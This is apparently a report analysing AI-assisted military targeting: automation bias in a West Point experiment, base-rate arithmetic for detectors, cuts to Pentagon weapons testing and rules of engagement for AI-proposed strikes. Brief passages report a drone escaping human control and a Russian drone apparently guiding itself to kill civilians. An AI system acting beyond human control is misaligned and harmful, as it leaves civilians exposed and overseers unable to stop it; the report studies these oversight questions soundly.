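Even these records would need careful reading. An analyst who studied a radar site last week may need only a minute to approve it today. Reviewers might reject none of 2,000 targets because they checked poorly, or because earlier stages had already removed the weak ones. The clearest evidence would come from adding targets known to be wrong to an exercise queue and counting how many the reviewers caught.

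### The West Point experiment

Researchers have tried something similar with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured what people did when an AI gave them advice, whereas Lushenko's surveys asked officers how far they would trust AI.

People reviewing a machine's recommendations can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on a recommendation more than the machine's accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is rejecting a recommendation that deserves to be followed. Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

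In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds without time pressure, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

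After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

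The percentages below have different bases, so they can't be compared from one row to the next.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | What the percentage is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% | five practice rounds per person |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% | 2,072 cadet trials and 6,254 public trials, with advice from an AI or a person |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) | 516 and 1,592 easier trials with AI advice |
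| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) | the same 516 and 1,592 trials |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | a statistical model of 870 easier trials with wrong AI advice, both groups together |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias as the public, and that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The first conclusion is stronger than the second.

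Kahn and colleagues say they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 trials appear to be nearly all the trials with AI advice, including ones in which the AI was right and ones in which it agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind.

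The 3.9 per cent understates how often cadets followed wrong advice, because it is a share of all trials and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. The model in the last row of the table includes only those trials, and its rates are about twice as high, but the gap between the groups remains.

The effect on the 45 per cent figure is worse. If the AI was right in about 258 of the 516 cadet trials, 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets failed to switch in almost nine out of ten of those 258. Most of the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The figure therefore doesn't prove that soldiers reject good advice nearly half the time.

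### How far the result carries

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would give with only two possible answers. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may be sensible. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

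The public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft's tail doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but deciding whether to believe an AI may depend on it. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from West Point. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they can't prove it.

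The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. A reviewer in the second week of a bombing campaign is tired, and she may know that people on her own side will die if she wrongly rejects a missile launcher. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could correct themselves only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for targeting because the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence on the Minab school would have made that kind of error.

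The cadets' job was probably easier than a real reviewer's for two reasons. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas in Maven the software often makes the first suggestion. In the easier rounds, they could also check the AI's advice against a picture of the aircraft. A reviewer who sees coordinates labelled "command post" can't make a similar check unless someone puts a recent image in the file.

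The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, an error rate no armed force would accept in a system it fielded. Better software may make reviewers less alert, since an analyst who has approved 95 good targets in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones.

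Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the advice came from a well-tested source (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that the source was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The public's rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. These rates are lower than those in the table and have a different, unexplained base. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of properly calibrated trust. But the advice was just as likely to be wrong under either label, so the cadets were relying on a label unrelated to accuracy. Relying on such labels is reasonable if the tests behind them are good, but dangerous otherwise.

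The earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), complicates the case for training. It gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand.

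If that pattern holds for soldiers, an afternoon's introduction to Maven could make a reviewer more likely to trust its output too readily than no training would. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. But it is a reason to judge training by how many wrong targets graduates catch rather than by certificates that record only attendance.

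### When the machine is right

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from foe failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine errors, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

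Telling Patriot crews to trust their machines less might have saved lives in 2003, but it would have been poor advice aboard the Vincennes. A better rule for the Vincennes would have been to hold fire when the crew's assessment of whether an aircraft was civilian differed from the system's. That rule would have helped the Patriot crews only if they had made their own assessment. It is also risky in air defence, because a ship that hesitates for a few seconds over a real attacker can be sunk.

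### Designs for a better review

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that existing oversight can't keep up with AI-enabled targeting and calls on armed forces to redesign it. Four changes would address the weaknesses described above: an independent second source, a recorded reason for each approval, a limit on each reviewer's workload and a right to stop a strike.

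The second source would probably be most useful for catching the invented building. Suppose software proposes 2,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers have a separate source that exposes four out of five mistakes, 20 wrong targets get through. If their second source is a copy of the same database entry, nearly all 100 get through, and the reviewers feel more certain about them.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best protection against automation bias is to make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The software's written explanation of why it chose a building therefore can't replace a recent photograph. A force could also copy the order of events at West Point by showing the reviewer the photograph and asking what the building is before revealing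 the software's answer.

This would be hardest with fleeting targets. A missile launcher may be visible for ten minutes, with one drone overhead and no other source. A commander might still be right to strike it, but the file should record that the strike relied on a single source.

An essay in War on the Rocks proposes using a second AI as a "live red team", which would continuously look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. Such a program could search for a telephone company's listing much faster than an analyst. But two programs that read the same outdated entry may make the same mistake, and a person still has to read the objections. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Hehir warns that an intelligence assessment partly made up by an AI could feed into a recommendation that someone approves within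 seconds. A second AI might catch the made-up material or treat it as genuine.

Requiring a written reason for approval would be less of a burden. Rules could require the reviewer to state in one sentence what makes the place a military target today, and to give the date of the newest evidence. A reviewer who had to write "database entry, two years old" beside the invented building would have some reason to hesitate. The weakness is that a busy reviewer will paste the same sentence into every file, or let a language model write it.

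Random checks would discourage that. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, written in 2022 about air strikes in general, argues that US forces routinely bypassed their disciplined targeting process, and proposes audits after strikes to deter this. Auditing one strike in 50 would have meant 40 audits for Stanley's 2,000 targets, which seems manageable. The auditors would need to include strikes that drew no complaints, because some victims may have no surviving relatives or neighbors to complain. An audit comes too late for people already killed, but it might expose a faulty database before the force uses it again.

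A limit on targets per reviewer is probably feasible, though it sounds like the most restrictive of the four. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and a person can concentrate for eight hours a day, one reviewer can handle 16 targets a day. Stanley's 96 hours required 500 a day, which would take 32 reviewers, or 63 if two people reviewed every target separately. The review time and working hours are invented. Experienced analysts, lawyers and commanders are also much scarcer than Maven accounts, but an armed force that can strike 500 targets a day can probably find a few dozen people to check them.

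No experiment has established what the limit should be. The cadets judged ten aircraft each, far too few to show how accuracy changes late in a long shift. A force would have to measure that itself, and would need exceptions for air defence and for units as short of people as Ukraine's. It would also have to stop staff from getting around the limit by counting 30 buildings as one "target".

The right to stop would let any reviewer halt a strike without first proving that the target was civilian. A commander could overrule the reviewer, but would have to give a reason in writing. This would make it easier to hold fire than to dismiss a warning about civilians. Dismissing such a warning was the fatal step on the Vincennes. The rule would help little with weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes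 and caused a tugboat to capsize.

Commanders would also have to want reviewers to use their right to refuse a target. War on the Rocks argues that commanders have a strong incentive to want this, because a mistaken strike puts their careers and possibly their liberty at risk. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. An officer whose commander counts targets will find it hard to reject one on a suspicion, so a force that wants reviewers to refuse targets would have to stop treating each refusal as lost output.

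## Whether testing can show that a system is fit for use

The West Point cadets gave more weight to advice labelled as well tested. Software that proposes targets would earn that label only if testers counted its mistakes under conditions like the user's. Such trials are hard to arrange, and the office that oversees the Pentagon's weapons tests has lost much of its staff since 2025.

Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a witness at the same September hearing as Mysyshyn, suggested asking whether an AI system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in the particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* describes him as an Air Force pilot with a doctorate in philosophy who was the Air Force department's first chief responsible AI ethics officer. In a 2026 book, he writes that AI could help commanders make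 sense of large amounts of sensor data, but that unwise use of machine learning can make them overconfident.

### Why trained software fails differently

The program that compares a target with the no-strike list is ordinary software. A programmer writes a rule, such as one requiring a warning if the target's coordinates lie within 200 metres of a listed hospital. If the warning doesn't appear, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it, and the same coordinates will then produce the warning every time.

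Nobody can write a rule like that for what a command post looks like from the air. Engineers instead train a program on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Given an image of a new building, the program estimates which label fits best. This estimate is the statistical inference in Chapa's first question. The program will mislabel some buildings even when nothing in it is broken, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. Retraining it to recognise telephone aerials may make it worse at something else. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it can't read a file, but a classifier trained without images of mud-brick compounds will usually label one anyway, sometimes with high confidence.

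An AI system's accuracy also depends on where the force uses it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that such systems are "trained, not programmed" and that nobody can reliably predict what they will do in conditions unlike their training. Lisa Porter, then a deputy under secretary of defense, told a House panel in 2018 that systems trained on one type of data typically do poorly on another, according to the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Address Getting Capabilities to Warfighters*. Seven years later, Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence And War* (2025) found that the department lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be.

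Maven contains both kinds of software, along with databases that people fill in. A system can therefore pass an image recognition test and still send missiles to the wrong place, as the outdated record of the Minab school shows.

Chapa's second question is about consequences, which depend on who can still intervene. If a detector mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, the error may waste a few minutes when an analyst is watching, but it may kill the crew when the detector is aboard a drone with no radio link. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they are right, nobody could have called off the attack,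 whether the drone had misidentified the victims or its makers had sent it to hit whatever it found.

The audit in the third question could be a log of what the software proposed and what the analyst did next, or an explanation of why the software made that proposal. The Pentagon seems to have lacked such a log for its 2024 strikes in Iraq. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to build in both kinds of audit from the start, and they consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions. Excluding those models would rule out a lot of modern image recognition, and it would be much easier to require a log.

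Logs would also help prevent people from blaming the software unfairly. In a letter to President Trump, Democratic representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia listed the Minab strike as an example of AI misuse, along with a near-miss in which US forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship (FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They said the public has a right to know if a chatbot's faulty advice killed the children. Leaked accounts suggest that an old database entry was the cause instead, and a published log could show which explanation is correct.

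### What "95 per cent accurate" means in a town

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of military objects and 95 per cent of civilian ones. A targeting cell runs it over a town with 10,000 buildings and vehicles, 100 of which are military. The detector flags 95 of the military objects, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is another 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or about 16 per cent.

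The detector is as accurate as advertised, but civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so mistaking even a small percentage of them for military objects produces many false alarms. At an army base, where military objects are more common, a far larger share of the detector's alarms would be correct, as the invented figures below show.

| Place (10,000 objects each) | Military objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
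|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| Mixed district | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| Town | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of army trucks and delivery vans will get the result in the first row. A commander who then reads "95 per cent" and bombs flagged buildings in a town would be wrong five times out of six. To get nine out of ten flags right in the town and still find 95 of the military objects, the detector would have to classify 99.9 per cent of the civilian ones correctly.

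A flag doesn't by itself lead to a strike, and a detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful, because it leaves analysts 590 objects to check instead of 10,000. But the analysts then have to do most of the sorting. If they reject nine in ten of the false flags and keep all the real ones, about 50 civilian objects stay on the list with the 95 military ones, so about a third of the list is still wrong. This assumes that the analysts don't defer to the software, which people often do.

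### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without an error. Its true error rate may still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, it has a 0.99 chance of getting any one trial right, so its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, testers can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

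When a system makes no mistakes in testing, statisticians can estimate the highest error rate it could plausibly have by dividing 3 by the number of trials. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, a force would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even a low error rate matters at the pace of the war with Iran, because an error rate of 1 per cent across 2,000 targets would mean 20 wrong ones.

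The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and military tests can easily violate both assumptions. If a drone films the same 10 buildings 30 times each on one sunny afternoon, the testers have 300 clips but closer to 10 independent trials. Ten trials without an error could not rule out an error rate of about 26 per cent.

Representative trials are even harder to arrange. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, because terrain varies from one battlefield to the next and civilians come and go. Simulations can't fully reproduce these conditions either. Assaad and Dorsey are right, but a force doesn't need data on every town if it knows which kinds of place its trials covered, because a commander can then see when a target lies outside them. A test certificate that named the building types,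 seasons and sensors covered would be more useful than one that gave a single percentage.

### Testing the staff along with the software

So far these calculations treat the software as if it worked alone, and companies mostly test their language models the same way. They give a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and compare its score with those of competing models. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey object that commanders can learn little from such scores about how a model will perform in a wartime headquarters, where people are rushed and work under superiors. They say that the labs set most of their own safety standards, and that models don't have to pass tests on international law or military decision support before they are sold.

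Only about 2 per cent of benchmarks concern defence, and most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. The Pentagon's AI office has published detailed guidelines for testing models, but CSIS says they lack an active collection of benchmarks based on military work. Such a collection would help with comparing products, but it wouldn't show whether a tired major notices that a record is two years old.

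Shoker and Dorsey therefore want forces to test the model together with its data and screens, the operators, the chain of command and the tempo. Testers could do this with the exercise queue with planted mistakes, described earlier as a check on reviewers, if they changed a few things at a time. Some teams would work through the same targets with the software and others without it. The testers would then raise the pace, say from 5 targets an hour to 20 and then to 60. The planted mistakes would include old database entries, recently opened clinics and cases where the software fails to give a warning it should have given.

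At each pace, the testers would record:

- how many of the planted mistakes the team approved
- how many sound targets it rejected
- whether anyone opened a recent image before approving
- whether the results got worse towards the end of a shift
- whether a junior analyst's objection reached the commander

If a team let through 2 of 50 mistakes at the slow pace and 15 of 50 at the fast one, the commander would know roughly where to set the limit. If teams with the software beat teams without it at every pace, that would be better evidence for Votel's and Cukor's case than anything now public.

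Such a trial has weaknesses. The staff would know it was an exercise and that some targets were probably wrong, so they would look harder than usual. Fifty planted mistakes is a small sample, so a team that caught them all might still miss about 6 per cent of mistakes in the long run. Trials like this also take experienced people away from other work for days.

Testers also have to measure the right thing. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon claim that two software additions, a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That would reduce an hour's work to under two minutes, which could greatly help an overloaded staff. But nobody has independently verified the claim, and the time saved doesn't show whether staff found more or fewer of the clinics and shelters.

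### After an update or a move to a new theatre

A test result applies to one version of the software in one kind of place. Maven, for example, has used both Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, and a trial with one provides very little evidence of how staff would do with the other. Assaad and Dorsey therefore treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life, including at each software update after deployment.

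Not every update needs a new team trial, but a full trial makes sense when the model, the screen layout or the job changes. After each change, engineers can automatically rerun a stored set of old cases to see whether the new version fails where the previous one succeeded. They should hide some cases from the developers, who will otherwise tune the software to pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making mission-specific benchmarks a formal part of Pentagon testing, partly so that buyers can drop weak products early.

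Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same until someone updates them. A system that keeps learning after deployment is harder to test, because it may behave differently next week from the way it behaved in the trial. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an enemy can exploit continual learning by using camouflage, decoys or electronic interference to distort the data the system learns from. A cautious force would switch off learning during operations and treat each batch of new training as an update.

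When a force moves to a new region, the buildings look different, and so does the proportion of military objects among them. A detector that did well around army bases can then perform like the one in the bottom row of the table, even if nobody has changed its code. Local staff could check for this with a fairly small sample. If they picked 500 objects at random in the new town and established by other means what each one was, only about five would be military, too few to show how many real targets the detector misses. But some 495 would be civilian, enough to show whether it wrongly flags 5 per cent of them or 15, and that rate matters more for protecting civilians. However, it is difficult to identify 500 objects in enemy territory, and the staff would have to admit that they didn't know what many of them were.

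### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's own rules already require much of this for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before fielding. It also requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software, and the services to test again after later changes to make sure that the safety features still work. Most autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before fielding, which lets officials read the test results before deciding whether to approve the weapon.

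The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials have to decide what rate is acceptable. Maven most likely does not need their review, so the staff of a large command could receive it without any of these officials having to see evidence of how often it is wrong.

### A smaller test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent check on weapons tests. It sets testing policy, oversees trials of major programmes and reports to Congress each year, while the armed services run their own test teams. Congress put it in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

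In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

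Reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different numbers. The office had 94 people at work before the order, so 46 would be about half. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) uses figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO started from 126 authorised civilian positions, and a fall from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76 per cent. The newspaper also reports that staffing "partially recovered" to 45 positions by September 2025. That equals the 30 civilians plus 15 service members in Hegseth's order, so the recovery may be only a different way of counting.

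The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. Some of the 92 left for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, mergers and cancellations. But as of February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route to the field. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these. Staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

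The remaining staff have taken on programmes outside their expertise. GAO (2026) found that the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can look. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload. GAO warned that weapons may reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had. The services' own testers continue to work, but the cuts have weakened an outside check on people who may want their programme to pass.

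The public has also lost access to the results. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That is a fair worry about future reports but a poor reason to hide the old ones, which any competent intelligence service could have copied years ago. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to post its annual reports online.

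### Fielding first and correcting later

Hegseth accepts less testing in exchange for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He would rather risk buying a disappointing product than leave troops without one they need. In January 2026 he ordered the department to become "AI-first" and launched a strategy to speed up adoption, The Nation reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the department is still too slow. It says the department remains stuck in experiments with OpenAI and Anthropic, even where the tools have proven results, while China speeds up.

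This side could make a better argument than it usually does, because a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses will probably go undetected in any affordable test, though it may show up within days in real operations. The 18th Airborne Corps improved Maven by finding faults through use, but it did so in exercises, where a wrong target only wasted a round.

Critics answer that errors in the field kill people. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* expects the cuts to send troops into combat with equipment nobody has properly vetted, and to waste more money on faulty weapons than they save. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that published Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), is more concerned with civilians. Wilkins's *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites the centre's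 2026 analysis as a warning that hurried deployment of untested AI could produce "unsafe systems" and "excessive civilian harm". Assaad and Dorsey accept trial and error for commercial software, where a bad release can be a nuisance, but doubt that armies can rely on later updates to fix the problems.

These are mostly forecasts, and nobody has published a count of deaths that more testing would have prevented. Whether or not the forecasts are right, an error in a system already in use can be corrected only if somebody notices it. A crew whose drone loses its way and crashes will report it the same day. But if software marks a telephone company as a command post and the bomb destroys it, the damage assessment may record a success, and the developers will hear nothing. Hegseth's "acquisition risk" then becomes operational risk, borne mostly by people in the building. Palantir added a check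 for inconsistent intelligence to its software only after the missiles had hit the school in Minab.

A force could get some of the benefit of real use without that drawback by running new software on live intelligence while hiding its proposals from the existing staff. Analysts would later compare the software's proposals with the staff's own list and investigate the differences. Over several months this could supply the thousands of varied cases that a test range can't. It would not show how staff behave once they can see the proposals, so a team trial would have to follow. In the middle of a war, a commander who is short of analysts may decide that he can't wait for either. He has much less excuse for skipping them when the targets are fixed buildings on a list that his staff began to prepare in peacetime.

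## What rules of engagement and civilian-harm staff add

A commander can limit how staff use targeting software that nobody has fully tested, most obviously through the rules of engagement, which bind everyone in the command and which leaders can change quickly. Israel's high command, for example, raised its limit on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack of October 2023. But a rule that protects civilians only works if somebody knows where the civilians are, and since early 2025 the Pentagon has lost many of the staff whose job was to find that out.

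### Writing AI into the rules

Current American rules of engagement are largely classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they mention AI. The rule described here is invented. Like rules for ordinary strikes, it covers what a force may attack, how sure it must be, who may approve an attack and when to stop.

A tank or a missile launcher has hardly any civilian use, so a clear picture will usually show if software has misidentified one. A building is military only because of who uses it, which a picture may not show. People are even harder to identify as military targets. The status of the man in Lebanon, for example, depended on the work he now did for Hezbollah. A cautious command could let software propose vehicles and weapons freely, buildings only with recent evidence, and people not at all. A commander fighting an armed group without uniforms or bases would object that this excludes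 most of his enemy. His analysts could still look for those people by other means, but more slowly.

The rule also has to specify how to confirm a proposal. US forces call the certainty they need about a target "positive identification". A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not set standard confidence levels for it (Department of Defense OIG, 2026). The Joint Staff replied that it had been instructed only to standardise the vocabulary of certainty. That is a fair reading, but it leaves an officer whose software reports 87 per cent confidence without a common standard to compare it with. The score may also be misleading, because it can be read as an 87 per cent probability only if testers have checked that about 87 in every 100 targets with that score are military.

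The inspector general also noted that joint doctrine is official advice, not an order. A limit on AI would therefore be weaker in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine than in rules of engagement.

For approval, the invented command might require a more senior officer as the expected harm rises:

| Expected civilian deaths | Who may approve | What the file must contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brigade commander | Evidence from the last 30 days, and either a software score of at least 95 or a second source |
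| 1 to 5 | Division commander | A second source, an image from the same day and a lawyer's written advice |
| More than 5 | Commander of the whole campaign | All of the above, and a reason why the strike can't wait |

A strike can stay within these limits and still be illegal, because five deaths may be excessive for a minor target. The table's top row also has a gap. If no sensor has seen a family in the cellar, the estimate is zero and the decision goes to the most junior officer. The command could close that gap by treating a building as occupied until someone has watched it for a full day.

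Finally, staff need to know when to stop strikes. The command could suspend all AI-proposed strikes on buildings when engineers install a new version of the software, or when an audit finds more mistakes than an agreed limit allows. After a strike on a wrong target, staff would withdraw every pending target that relied on the same source. That might matter more than disciplining the reviewer, since a database with one outdated entry probably has others.

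### The same software at four thresholds

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 buildings in a week, all with an estimate of no civilian deaths. Of these, 200 score 95 or more, and 2 per cent of them are wrong; 300 score between 85 and 94, with 10 per cent wrong; and 500 score between 70 and 84, with 30 per cent wrong. Buildings at or above the threshold don't need a second source. The rest do, and the second source exposes four out of five mistakes. The force eventually strikes every building that passes.

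| Score needed to skip the second source | Buildings that skip it | Wrong strikes among them | Wrong strikes among the rest | Wrong strikes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No building may skip it | 0 | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 95 | 200 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| 85 | 500 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 184 | 0 | 184 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 70 more than quadruples the wrong strikes without any change to the software. Engineers would normally have to retest the software after changing its code, but a staff officer might change the threshold in a minute.

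The top two rows should interest anyone who wants speed. Letting the 200 best-scoring buildings skip the second source saves 200 checks and adds about three wrong strikes. Some commanders would accept that and others wouldn't, but they would know what they were choosing. Lowering the cutoff score to 70 saves another 800 checks and adds 144 wrong strikes, which would be very hard to defend because buildings can't move while someone checks them.

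The example favors the software by assuming that high scores go with few mistakes. A school that every database lists as a naval facility could score very high, since the score may reflect how closely a building matches the records and not how old the records are. The invented rule therefore also includes a date requirement for the evidence.

Strict rules can cause long delays, as Deptula's account of 45-day approvals in Syria shows. A command could reduce these delays by exempting troops under fire and air defence, and keeping the strict rules for planned strikes on fixed targets. Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals, "No more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement," in a speech quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. He wasn't talking about AI in particular. If a command had a threshold of 95 and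 lowered it to 70, the public would probably not find out until someone leaked it.

### What the 2022 action plan set up

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) was meant to give commanders a permanent staff who understood civilian life around their targets. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered the plan after studies and investigations of past incidents. According to a footnote in the plan, the law of war does not require these measures, and US forces routinely follow stricter standards than the law requires as a matter of policy. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a department-wide instruction issued in December, made this work standing policy.

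The hub was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required in the defence act for fiscal 2023. Planners wanted about 30 people at first and expected to need 50 to 70 eventually. The centre would work with new staff elsewhere in the armed forces.

Civilian-harm staff do much of their work before a strike. Civilian environment teams explain to commanders how people live in an area and which services they depend on. Red teams, whose job is to argue against a plan, look for mistaken targets. In the invented example of the building on the edge of town, a red team would ask how the building would look if the enemy had already left, and might notice that it would look the same. The centre's specialists also help commands write policies, plan operations and run exercises.

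During operations, civilian-harm officers inside each command run working groups that bring this knowledge into the command's other work. They can ask the centre for advice or deployable staff. After a strike, civilian harm assessment cells work out whether it hurt civilians. The centre stores the data, looks for trends and checks whether commands still follow the lessons of earlier mistakes.

The plan does not include maintaining the no-strike list among the centre's duties, but the list depends on this kind of work. The new clinic on the ground floor will appear on it only if somebody learns that the clinic exists, reports it and checks that it was added. An environment team could do that before a strike. If an assessment cell found that a strike had destroyed an unlisted clinic, it could at least get the neighbouring ones registered.

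The inspector general reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency was designated to produce analysis on the civilian environment, but that the commands' intelligence products did not yet include this knowledge. The coordinates for the Minab school were reportedly based on outdated data from the same agency.

### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense OIG began its review in October 2024, before Hegseth took office, and published it on 13 May 2026, so its investigators could compare the programme before and after the cuts. By February 2025 they judged seven of the plan's 11 objectives mostly complete and the others partly complete, although an appendix lists only six as mostly complete.

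The plan was already in some trouble, and it would be unfair to blame Hegseth for all of it. Fourteen parts of the department told investigators that they struggled to hire and train qualified people. The senior steering committee took until December 2024 to settle who was responsible for each of the 133 actions, and even then some entries named only "combatant commands". The committee tracked progress with a tool whose data one policy official called incomplete and inaccurate.

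What happened next was different in kind:

| Part of the programme | By February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Had met seven times since December 2022 | Had held no further meeting by September 2025 |
| Data platform for civilian-harm records | Three of five test releases finished, first use planned for 1 October 2025 | The Army stopped funding it and did not deliver it |
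| Center of Excellence | Was training staff and supporting commands | Lost many of its staff and its leaders |
| Civilian-harm officers | In post at most commands | Many moved to other jobs |
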